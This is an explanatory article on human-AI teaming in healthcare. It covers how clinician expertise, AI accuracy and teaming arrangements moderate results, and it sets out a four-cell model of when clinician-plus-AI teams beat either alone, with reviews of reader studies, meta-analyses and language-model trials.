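# Human-AI teaming in healthcare: how clinician, machine and team factors change the results

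## What it means for human-AI teaming to be moderated

Human-AI teaming in healthcare means clinicians and AI systems working together on a clinical task, such as reading a scan, sorting urgent cases from routine ones or choosing a drug dose. Usually the AI system produces a finding, a score or a draft, and a clinician decides what to do with it. Much of the research compares how well clinicians do with and without such a system. The results differ between studies, and often between groups of clinicians in the same study.

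*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* compared readers at three levels of experience, with and without a tool for detecting cerebral aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) on magnetic resonance scans. The tool's effect on specificity, the share of aneurysm-free patients whom readers correctly clear, differed with experience. Average specificity across all readers was 0.79 both with and without the tool, but using the tool lowered it from 0.81 to 0.66 for inexperienced readers and raised it from 0.70 to 0.79 for moderately experienced readers.

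An average effect hides this because it is a weighted sum of the effects in each group. If a department has only these two kinds of reader and the inexperienced ones read a share w of the scans, the tool changes the department's specificity by −0.15w + 0.09(1 − w). The change is zero when w is 0.375, positive when w is smaller and negative when it is larger. A night shift staffed only by juniors would lose 15 percentage points of specificity, though a manager relying on the published average would have expected no change. Chance could account for either group's shift (p = 0.20 and p = 0.43), so the figures show how an average can mislead but do not establish that this tool harms juniors' performance.

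In other small studies too, performance with AI support rose for less specialized clinicians and fell for specialists. In *An integrated system from microscopy to AI for real-time object detection*, a study of cells from the lining of the womb, AI support raised the accuracy of two pathologists from outside the specialty (0.70 to 0.75 and 0.65 to 0.80) and lowered that of the one gynecological specialist (0.80 to 0.75). Mean accuracy rose by five points even though the most accurate pathologist got worse. With only three participants, this is weak evidence, and the authors call the result purely descriptive. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* found the same pattern in 2014 with an earlier generation of mammography software, which raised residents' sensitivity from 63% to 68%, while breast radiologists' sensitivity went from 74% to 73%.

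### Main effects, moderators and mediators

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across everyone in a study. In the aneurysm study, the tool's main effect on sensitivity (the share of patients with an aneurysm whom readers catch) was a rise from 0.88 to 0.97. Experience also affected sensitivity, which without the tool was 0.69 for inexperienced readers and 0.97 for moderately experienced readers.

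A moderator is a factor that changes the size or direction of the AI's effect. For a factor m, such as experience, write the effect as

Δ(m) = P(correct with AI, given m) − P(correct without AI, given m).

The factor moderates the effect if Δ differs between values of m. Experience does so here, since the tool added 0.31 to the sensitivity of inexperienced readers and nothing to that of moderately experienced readers, whose sensitivity was already 0.97 and could hardly rise further. Moderation is easily confused with the main effect of experience, which is that experienced readers do better overall, regardless of how much they gain from the tool. Showing that two values of Δ differ by more than chance requires a statistical test of the difference between them. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another are not enough to establish that difference.

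A mediator is a step through which an effect works. The aneurysm tool marks a spot on the image, and the reader accepts or dismisses the mark before making a diagnosis, so acceptance is the mediator. A reader who accepts nearly every mark accepts the false ones along with the correct ones, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The inexperienced readers showed this pattern, with sensitivity rising from 0.69 to 1.00 and specificity falling from 0.81 to 0.66. The likely mechanism, named in the study's title, is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Reading time is another candidate, because inexperienced readers spent 164 seconds on a scan with the tool and 228 without it. But the more experienced groups also read faster with no comparable loss of specificity, so haste alone is a poor explanation.

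The distinction is useful in practice because a manager knows a reader's experience before switching the tool on and can use it to decide who gets the tool. But the manager can see how often readers accept false marks only once they are using the tool, and the remedy then is to change how they work with it.

### Terms for the result and the arrangement

Augmentation means that the clinician with AI does better than the clinician alone. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that the clinician with AI does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. In *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies*, the AI alone had an accuracy of 0.79, and inexperienced residents improved from 0.72 to 0.76 with its help. This is augmentation without complementarity, because they would have scored higher by copying the AI's answers. Experienced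 residents scored 0.82 both with and without the AI, so they were more accurate than the AI but gained no accuracy from using it. Their sensitivity rose from 72% to 78%, while their specificity fell from 84% to 81%.

Most such figures come from reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases with and without AI and researchers score their answers against a reference. In the cytology study, which followed a common procedure, each evaluator read the slides unaided, then read them again two weeks later with AI support, in a new random order to reduce the effect of memory. This design isolates the effect of the tool well, but it leaves out most of what surrounds a decision on a ward, including interruptions, colleagues and consequences for a patient.

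Teaming mode specifies whether the clinician or the AI assesses the case first, what information each gets and who makes the decision. In simultaneous mode, the clinician sees the case and the AI's output together. In sequential mode, the clinician records a judgment before seeing the output and may then revise that judgment.

The word "team" is disputed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report on military uses of AI, applies it to any group of at least one person and at least one AI system that must coordinate to finish a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word misleads users about what a machine can do, and prefers terms such as "supertools" that make clear the human is in control. The committee kept "team" because interdependent members' joint performance is not the sum of their separate performances, and added that the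 word does not imply equal authority or responsibility. The same reasoning applies to the knee study, where nobody could have predicted the residents' assisted scores from the two unassisted ones.

### Human, machine and team factors

Researchers usually group candidate moderators by their source. The grouping below has three main sources, the clinician, the machine and the team, and some schemes add the clinical task as a fourth.

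| Group | Factors | In aneurysm reading |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Expertise, skill, attitude to AI | Years of reading such scans; sensitivity without the tool; readiness to accept a mark |
| Machine | Accuracy, type of error, form of output | Share of scans the tool gets right; missed aneurysms or false marks; a mark, a probability or an explanation |
| Team | Order of work, roles, training, workload | Whether the reader looks before the marks appear; who signs the report; practice on the tool's known errors; scans per shift |
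| Task (some schemes) | Difficulty, time pressure, risk | A tiny aneurysm or a large one; an emergency or a routine follow-up |

Expertise and skill often go together, but they are different factors. Expertise comes from training and experience, while skill is how well a clinician performs unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* grouped physicians by skill and found that the AI mainly benefited those with lower unassisted accuracy. The task mattered too, as the benefit was concentrated in harder cases and absent in the easiest quarter, though both analyses were exploratory. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* compared examiners by expertise in diagnosing Barrett's esophagus, a precancerous change in the gullet. It found that experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis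 even though the AI's suggestion was correct.

The framework comes from research on human teams, particularly the input-process-output model, which *Utilising simulation to address national workforce and quality priorities* traces to McGrath's work on group effectiveness. In *Applying a Model of Teamwork Processes to Emergency Medical Services*, inputs are the members' characteristics and resources, and the demands of the task. Processes are the interdependent actions that turn inputs into outputs, which include performance and the satisfaction of patients and staff. Later versions replaced "process" with "mediator" to include states such as trust, which are not actions. In the version in *Teamwork and implementation of innovations in healthcare and human service settings*, the outcomes of one round also become inputs to the next.

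The model needed little change to apply to AI. *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* applies it to mixed teams of people and machines, and Korentsides, Miller and colleagues (2026) offer a version for intensive care in *An IMOI model for human-AI teams in critical care settings*. But the original model treats inputs as causes of the outcome. Calling an input a moderator makes the stronger claim that it changes the AI's effect on the outcome, and a list of inputs is not evidence for that.

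Published schemes also differ in what they count. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups the human factors under four dimensions of a team: cognition, control, transaction and relationship. *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance* (Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler) reviews 206 studies from many industries and identifies 24 factors under AI, human, interaction and task. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) looks only for clinician and technology factors, and includes 45 medical studies with at least 30 decision-makers each. Expertise appears in 34 of the 45 medical studies but only 22 of the 206 cross-industry studies. Of the medical studies, 19 looked at explanations, 13 at whether the AI's advice was correct, 11 at clinicians'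 prior attitudes and one at the order of advice and judgment. These counts show how often each factor was studied, so a factor with a low count may be weak or may simply lack studies. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), which covers 104 studies in settings from gaming to aviation, lists performance first among the aspects studied, followed by trust, so its list mixes an outcome with something that might influence it.

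Trust is the clearest example of the confusion over what counts as a moderator. Göndöcs and colleagues classify it as a human factor, the model for hybrid teams treats it as a mediator, and Jackson and colleagues record it both as a starting attitude and as an outcome. These can all be right, depending on when researchers measure trust. A radiologist's trust before the first scan can moderate the tool's effect, while changes in trust as the tool's marks appear are part of how that effect comes about.

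The factors also depend on one another. In the knee study, inexperienced residents lost specificity over all conditions combined (78% to 74%), but where the AI's predictions were more reliable, they improved on accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Advice to give the tool to junior readers should therefore state how accurate it is on the conditions they will read. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes a related argument from two earlier studies, one in which the most junior readers gained most from AI and one in which inexperienced readers were the most susceptible to its errors. Those studies covered different tasks, so combining their findings is an inference that neither study tested.

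The effect of an AI's form of output also depends on the user. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined an AI that withholds some of its predictions. Clinicians who had never used such a system lost 12 percentage points of accuracy when they saw every prediction, and regained only 3 when some were withheld. Clinicians with previous experience of such systems lost 9 points and regained all 9. The researchers asked about previous use at the end of a survey rather than assigning it, so some other difference between the 181 newcomers and the 78 experienced users may explain the result.

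The machine's accuracy may also depend partly on who uses it. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports on a study of brain scans by Severin Schramm's team at the Technical University of Munich, in which readers supplied the input to a language model. The model was more accurate with more experienced readers, but those readers benefited less from using it.

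Göndöcs and colleagues draw links of this kind as a graph of dependencies, many of them non-linear. They built it by coding the findings of individual papers, so it shows which links researchers have reported but not how strong they are. In 2022, the National Academies committee had found no model that quantified the relative importance of the factors in human-AI teams.

### The evidence from 140 healthcare studies

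Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the medical literature more widely in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without pooling the results into one effect. They found 17,463 records and kept 140 empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, 26 treatment decisions, 20 screening and triage, and 11 administrative work, with some studies in more than one category.

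Only 86 of the 140 studies compared clinicians working alone with clinicians working with AI. The other 54 used interviews, surveys and other designs that cannot show augmentation, meaning that clinicians perform better with AI than without it. Showing complementarity, where the team outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone, also requires measuring the AI alone. Only 36 of the 67 comparative studies in diagnosis reported that measurement.

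Of the 140 studies in the review, 121 (about 86%) reported positive findings, but Strong and colleagues say this is not an estimate of effectiveness. A study counted as positive if it had a favorable result on whatever outcome it had chosen, so a rise in cancer detection counts the same as a favorable staff questionnaire. Many of the studies took place in controlled settings, and few followed the result through to patients. The reviewers did not formally assess risk of bias or publication bias, and they think the literature probably over-represents positive results. They count 76 positive results among the comparative studies (whose total they give as 87 in this passage), so the other 45 of the 121, more than a third, came from studies that did not compare clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it.

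The figure is also a poor guide to moderators because a tally of studies, like an average, hides differences within each study. The aneurysm study would count as a success on its overall sensitivity, and the inexperienced readers' extra false alarms would disappear. Strong and colleagues noticed signs that less experienced clinicians gain more from AI, but they did not systematically extract results by expertise and offer the idea as a hypothesis. They also cite a reliability analysis of 52 clinical studies which, in their description, found that AI can augment clinicians' performance, that full complementarity is uncommon, and that effects vary with teaming mode and clinician expertise.

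## Comparing the clinician, the AI and the two together

Choosing a clinician-AI arrangement starts with measuring how often the clinician is right alone (H), how often the AI is right alone (A) and how often the two are right together (T). Augmentation means that T is higher than H, and complementarity means that T is higher than both H and A. A department that measures only H and T can tell whether its clinicians improved with the AI, but not whether they would have improved more by always accepting its answer.

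The clinician, the AI and the two together should all be tested on the same cases, because different cases are hard for clinicians and for AI systems. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians, from residents to senior specialists, with PULSE, an agent that combines a medical language model with scientific literature search. The physicians' accuracy fell as diseases became rarer, while the agent's stayed stable, so the agent's lead depends on how many rare diseases the test contains.

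Clinicians tested without AI should also have the resources they normally use. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a test on 56 difficult cases in which a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians. Those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so their score is a poor estimate of H for any real clinic.

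Measuring the AI alone (A) also needs care, because the same model can score differently depending on how people access it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from real requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. When the researchers entered cases into clinical AI products by hand, the products scored lower than they did through automated requests, whenever both results were available. The two rounds of testing were done at different times, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a hospital should test the product its staff will use, with the kind of question they will type.

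Small samples also make these comparisons unreliable. With 50 cases, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. When the clinician's accuracy (H) and the AI's (A) are close, chance largely decides which is higher. The higher score is more likely to have been inflated by luck, so using it as the bar for complementarity sets the bar slightly too high. If the team scores a point or two below the AI on 50 cases, that is very weak evidence that the team is less accurate.

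### Results across 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, they kept 74, containing 106 experiments and 370 effects. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and their tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. At least 20 of the experiments were medical, according to Medical Economics. The results therefore describe people working with AI in general, and only a minority of the evidence comes from clinicians.

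To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two conditions in standard deviations:

g = J × (mean with AI − mean of the baseline) / standard deviation,

where J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If clinicians' individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.64 would be a gain of about 6.4 points.

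People working with AI did better on average than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The experiments therefore showed augmentation on average, but not complementarity. Both results can hold because the AI outperformed the human alone in 249 of the 370 effects.

The average effect of −0.23 poorly predicts the result of any single arrangement because the underlying effects varied so widely. Their variance was 1.19, giving a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for the sources of that spread by testing one moderator at a time.

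| Factor | Values compared | g against the better of human or AI | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is better alone | Human / AI | 0.46 / −0.54 | Yes |
| Type of task | Creating content / deciding | 0.19 / −0.27 | Yes |
| Explanation of the AI's output | Shown / not shown | −0.25 / −0.21 | No |
| AI's confidence | Shown / not shown | −0.12 / −0.29 | No |
| Participants' expertise | Expert / non-expert | −0.23 / −0.23 | No |
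| Source of participants | Online crowdworkers / others | −0.29 / −0.14 | No |
| Division of labor fixed in advance | Yes / no | 0.22 / −0.24 | No |

Whether the human or the AI performed better alone had by far the largest effect, partly because of how complementarity is measured. When the human is better alone, complementarity compares the team with the human, just as augmentation does. Vaccaro and colleagues got a g of 0.39 for both when they analyzed those effects separately. When the AI is better alone, complementarity compares the team with the AI instead. People gained more from a stronger AI (0.74 over their own unaided performance, against 0.40 when they were better than the AI), but they still performed well below the AI alone.

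The better result for creation tasks may reflect how well people and the AI each performed alone, rather than the type of task, so it may not apply to AI that drafts letters and summaries. In creation tasks, people with AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 standard deviations and people alone by 0.52. Subtracting these figures puts people ahead of the AI by roughly half a standard deviation, though the estimate is rough because the standard deviations differ. The same subtraction for decision tasks puts the AI ahead by about 0.4. So people were still better than the AI at most of the creation tasks, and all of those experiments appeared by mid-2023, before language models became as capable as they are now. Only 34 effects came from creation tasks, and their average gain did not differ significantly from zero.

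The same doubt applies to the other significant moderators. Pairs did much worse than the better partner when the task used numeric data (−1.08) and about as well when it used images (0.07). Their results also improved with publication year, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. The analysis tested each factor separately, so these figures don't isolate its effect from that of relative performance.

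Vaccaro and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude from the null results that researchers may want to put less effort into explanations and confidence displays. The average difference would be near zero if explanations did nothing, but also if good explanations helped and misleading ones did harm. They expect their factors to interact but had too few studies to check. The null result for division of labor is weaker still, since it rests on four effects from three experiments. They also left some plausible factors uncoded, such as feedback to participants, which a later re-analysis of their data examines.

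Vaccaro and colleagues found publication bias in the comparison with people alone (p = 0.002), which suggests that journals and researchers favor studies where AI helps. They did not correct for it, so the true gain over unaided people is probably smaller than 0.64. They found no sign of bias in the comparison with the better partner (p = 0.44). That estimate, −0.23, was also more robust, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 when they dropped any single effect, experiment or paper.

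Peng Liu and colleagues' reliability analysis of 52 clinical studies, mentioned earlier, had results in the same direction, according to the abstract in Fitton's post *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025).

### The four-cell table

To understand why a clinician and an AI together can do worse than the better of the two alone, we have to look at individual cases as well as averages. If each judges a case without seeing the other's answer, there are four possibilities: both are right, only the clinician is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong.

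| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right alone** | Both right: the team is right | Only clinician right: the team is right at rate s |
| **Clinician wrong alone** | Only AI right: the team is right at rate d | Both wrong: the team is wrong |

The retention rate, s, is the share of cases in which a clinician who would be right alone stays right when the AI is wrong. The correction rate, d, is the share in which a clinician who would be wrong alone becomes right when the AI is right. Multiplying each cell's share of cases by the chance of a right final answer in that cell, and adding up, gives the team's accuracy:

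T = P(both right) + s × P(only clinician right) + d × P(only AI right).

The formula depends on four assumptions:

- Agreement settles the case. Two matching right answers stay right, and two wrong answers stay wrong. This is close to true for a yes-or-no question, but with many possible diagnoses, two different wrong answers can lead a clinician to a third that is right.
- Having the AI does not change the clinician's own judgment. If clinicians look less carefully because they expect help, cases move between cells before s and d come into play.
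- s and d are averages for one tool, one group of clinicians and one mix of cases. A new version of the tool can change them.
- All errors count the same. Where a miss is worse than a false alarm, one can fill in the table twice, once for patients with the disease and once for patients without it. T is then the team's sensitivity in the first table and its specificity in the second.

Researchers on reliance already measure s and d under other names. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme that sorts cases by whether the person's first answer was right, whether the AI's advice was right, and whether the person switched. Its "relative self-reliance" corresponds to s and its "relative AI-reliance" to d. The scheme requires a first answer recorded before the advice appears. If clinicians see the AI's output from the start, researchers have to estimate s and d by comparing the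 clinicians' answers with those from a separate unaided reading. Clinicians sometimes give different answers when they read the same scan twice, so some of the right answers that seem to be lost because of the AI would have been lost without it.

Subtracting H and A from the formula shows what each standard demands:

T − H = d × P(only AI right) − (1 − s) × P(only clinician right)

T − A = s × P(only clinician right) − (1 − d) × P(only AI right)

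A clinician and an AI together do better than the clinician alone if the AI's advice changes more of the clinician's answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. They do better than the AI alone if the clinician corrects the AI's errors more often than they reject its good corrections.

Complementarity is impossible unless s and d add up to more than 1. If a clinician follows the AI in a fixed share r of disagreements, regardless of whether it is right, then d = r and s = 1 − r, and the formula reduces to T = (1 − r) × H + r × A. This is a weighted average of the two separate accuracies, so it cannot exceed the higher one. To do better, a clinician must accept the AI's advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the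 difference.

### A worked example

Take a clinician who is right in 80% of cases and an AI that is right in 88%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% of cases, only the clinician in 9.6%, only the AI in 17.6% and neither in 2.4%. Suppose the clinician accepts 60% of the AI's good corrections, so d = 0.6. The team's accuracy is then

T = 70.4 + 0.6 × 17.6 + 9.6s = 80.96 + 9.6s.

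This beats the clinician's 80% even if s is 0 and the clinician gives up every right answer that the AI contradicts. To beat the AI's 88%, s must exceed 7.04 / 9.6, or about 0.73.

The clinician's and the AI's errors are often correlated, because a feature such as a faint lesion can make a case hard for both. With the same two accuracies but overlapping errors, both might be right in 75% of cases, only the clinician in 5%, only the AI in 13% and neither in 7%. At d = 0.6, team accuracy is then T = 82.8 + 5s. Even if the clinician holds on to every right answer (s = 1), the team reaches only 87.8%, just below the AI's 88%.

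| Errors | Both right | Only clinician right | Only AI right | Both wrong | T at d = 0.6, s = 0.8 | T at d = 0.6, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70.4% | 9.6% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| Overlapping | 75% | 5% | 13% | 7% | 86.8% | 87.8% |

Two departments could therefore buy the same AI, employ equally accurate clinicians who treat its advice in the same way, and still fall on opposite sides of the line. To find out which side they are on, they need the clinician's and the AI's answers to each case as well as H and A, so that they can count how often the AI is wrong when the clinician is right.

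### Why the better partner matters so much

The formula can reproduce the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in the 106 experiments by assuming that people mostly trust themselves. In this example, they keep 90% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, but accept only 30% of the AI's right answers when they are wrong themselves. If their errors are independent, a clinician with 80% accuracy working with an AI at 88% reaches 84.3%, which is 4.3 points better than the clinician alone but 3.7 points worse than the AI alone. If the clinician is at 88% and the AI at 80%, they reach 89.1% together. The clinician then gains only 1.1 points, but the team achieves complementarity because it is more accurate than either of them alone.

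They suggest instead that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while people classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

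The formula gives a rough estimate that participants who followed the AI in 78% of disagreements, without knowing when it was right, would have scored 69% on the hotel reviews. They could therefore have reached that score without judging the advice at all. On the bird task, if errors were independent, participants must have settled about 86% of disagreements correctly to reach 90%. Trusting themselves by default, as described above, would have taken them only to about 83%. So people seem to have judged the AI's advice better on the task they knew better. Trusting oneself by default explains part of the general pattern, and better judgment explains some of the rest.

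Both explanations imply that complementarity gets harder as AI improves, because a better AI leaves fewer errors for the clinician to catch and offers more good corrections that the clinician can refuse. Assuming again that errors are independent, a clinician who is 80% accurate and never gives up a right answer must accept 45% of the AI's good corrections to match an AI that is 88% accurate, and 79% to match one that is 95% accurate.

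### Trials with language models

In recent trials of language models, the AI has been stronger than the clinicians. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists working in France, to diagnose difficult written cases. They randomly assigned 53 to see suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 after giving a first answer, and 44 to work without it. Participants had the correct diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

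The trial also gives a direct estimate of d. In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and the AI's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these, so d was about 0.48. With H at 37.2% and A at 77.1%, that is too low for the team to match the AI, however the participants' errors overlapped with the AI's. Participants would have needed to accept 64% of GPT-5's good corrections even if they had been right on every case it missed and had never given up those right answers. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have needed to accept 82%.

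In the other direction, only 1 of 69 initially right answers turned wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the initially right answers, including those where the AI agreed, but s should be calculated only from those where the AI was wrong. The true loss rate is therefore higher than 1 in 69, and s is lower than 0.99. The size of the difference depends on how often GPT-5 contradicted a right answer.

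Participants in the AI group got 25.4% of their first answers right, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. The gap may be due to chance, or participants who knew that help was coming may have put less effort into their first attempt, which would violate the formula's assumption that the clinician's own judgment stays the same. The AI's effect also looks much larger when measured from those first answers (32 percentage points) than when measured against the other group (20 points). The comparison between groups is the better estimate of augmentation because participants were randomized.

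Other trials differ in how much the AI helped clinicians, but in each the AI alone did best. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model improved clinicians' diagnosis by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while the model alone scored 16 points higher than clinicians with or without access. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians assisted by AI did clearly better than those using conventional resources, but worse than the AI alone.

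Clinicians and AI may have more potential to complement each other in treatment planning than in diagnosis. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 101 US generalist physicians, each of whom wrote plans for six of the specialist-advice cases: two with conventional resources such as internet search, two with a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, had rated each possible action for benefit and harm. Plans gained points for appropriate actions and lost points for harmful ones, with more weight on severe errors. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but still lower than many AI systems did alone.

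The chat records help explain why. Physicians who used the assistant exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. They left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans, but also included good actions it had missed. Because a plan is a list of actions, two incomplete plans can be merged, unlike two conflicting diagnoses. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added all the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's own answers in those conversations.

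That calculation probably overstates how well the merged plans would work in practice. The scoring counts medical harm but not money or staff time, so an extra test that does the patient no harm barely lowers a plan's score, even if it takes a lot of the clinic's money or time. Most of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, and merging lists easily reduces those. A fair test would have physicians work from the merged list and decide what to cut.

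Some recent comparisons don't test clinicians and AI working together. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) scored physicians and five AI systems separately on primary care cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, physicians scored 66.9 for their choice of diagnostic tests and the AI systems scored between 72.1 and 90.3. For initial treatment, physicians scored 61.2 and the AI systems between 62.9 and 86.6. Evaluators judged 20.7% of the physicians' work poor or very poor, against 5.3% for Doctorina, the specialized clinical system in the study. The scale was exploratory, but Doctorina's lead of more than 22 points on both tests and treatment is too large to dismiss. A clinic buying an AI system should also note the range of scores, because the weakest system was only about as good as the physicians at choosing treatment, while the strongest was far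 better.

### The case for AI working alone

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three coauthors argued in the medical journal JAMA that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone at a cognitive task, it is also better than the two together, so a physician who checks its work is likely to make care worse. The opening of their essay is on the website of Khosla Ventures, a coauthor's investment firm, under the title *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some clinical workflows by 2030. According to Medical Economics, they rely on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the analysis of 52 clinical studies, and research showing that people tend to override algorithms even after learning the algorithm is more accurate. Two of the four have financial interests in medical AI.

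The four-cell table shows when their argument holds. A physician makes a better AI worse if the physician rejects its good corrections more often than they catch its errors. The kidney trial easily meets this condition, but the condition need not hold whenever A exceeds H. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a counterexample from rehabilitation, in which therapists alone assessed patients with 75% accuracy and the AI with 87%. When the therapists gave feedback on the features the AI was using and the AI then made the assessment, accuracy rose to 93%. The therapists helped, despite being less accurate alone, because they supplied information instead of a verdict. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a similar result from Lam and colleagues, who reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that input from physicians improved language models' diagnostic performance on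 complex cases.

Whether AI alone is ahead in ordinary practice is also less certain than the essay suggests. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* that rigorous, patient-centered evidence remains scarce. Bentegeac and colleagues report that the review covered 4,609 studies and found that language models outperformed people in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies used models that are now out of date, so 33% is a low estimate for current systems. The effect of realism is harder to discount, because whoever wrote the case has already selected the relevant facts, which is part of a clinician's work. Emanuel and his coauthors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations.

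In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a coauthor of the NOHARM trial, raises an objection based on medicine's experience with quality improvement. Ranji refers to a traditional way of assessing care by its structure, processes and outcomes for patients. Scores on written cases provide some evidence about the quality of decisions, which are part of the process, but they don't show whether patients end up healthier.

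### Whether complementarity is the right standard

Some researchers think complementarity is the wrong goal, or at least too narrow a one. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a yes-or-no property that a team has on a dataset if its error is lower than both the human's and the AI's. They raise four objections. The concept has little theory behind it to explain how people and AI should combine their judgments. Measuring it requires the correct answers, so it can be used to assess past cases but not to help a clinician decide whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's for a current patient. It considers only relative accuracy, so a poor clinician and a poor AI can achieve it by having a slightly lower error together than either has alone, and a team can achieve it overall while performing poorly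 for a subgroup of patients. It also ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it.

The objection about timing is correct, but it applies equally to sensitivity, specificity and every other accuracy figure in medicine. Past performance is still a reason to trust or distrust a procedure. Ferrario and colleagues reach a similar position, and propose keeping complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside others such as whether its performance holds up after the AI is updated.

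The objection about time is stronger, because a small gain in accuracy can take a lot of it. In the example of the self-trusting clinician, the AI raised accuracy from 80% to 84.3%. If reading its output takes one extra minute per case, each additional correct decision takes about 23 minutes of a clinician's time. That would be little time for a cancer diagnosis but a lot for a minor coding decision, even with the same accuracy figures. Managers also cannot assume that AI saves time elsewhere. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at an eye department in Kyoto, physicians who edited AI drafts of discharge summaries finished 59 seconds sooner on average than those who wrote from scratch, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. Discharge referrals took longer with the AI drafts.

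In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) argue that complementarity should be the goal, because without it one could use the human or the AI alone. They also insist that people keep authority over consequential decisions, because an AI cannot bear responsibility for harm. These positions are in tension. If a person has to decide, using the AI alone is not an option, so a team that performs worse than the AI alone should not be given up for that reason.

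Several authors therefore argue that augmentation is the relevant standard in clinical work. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* states that the question for practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, which matches rules that require human oversight. The American Medical Association takes a similar view of the physician's role. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, notes in its summary of the JAMA essay that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability are based on human supervision. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a suitable measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where a person might catch rare but very serious errors that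 do not show up in average accuracy.

Few studies have tested whether clinicians catch the most serious errors. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely measure them. A hospital that keeps a clinician in charge to catch these errors should check whether clinicians do so by filling in the four-cell table for severe cases alone.

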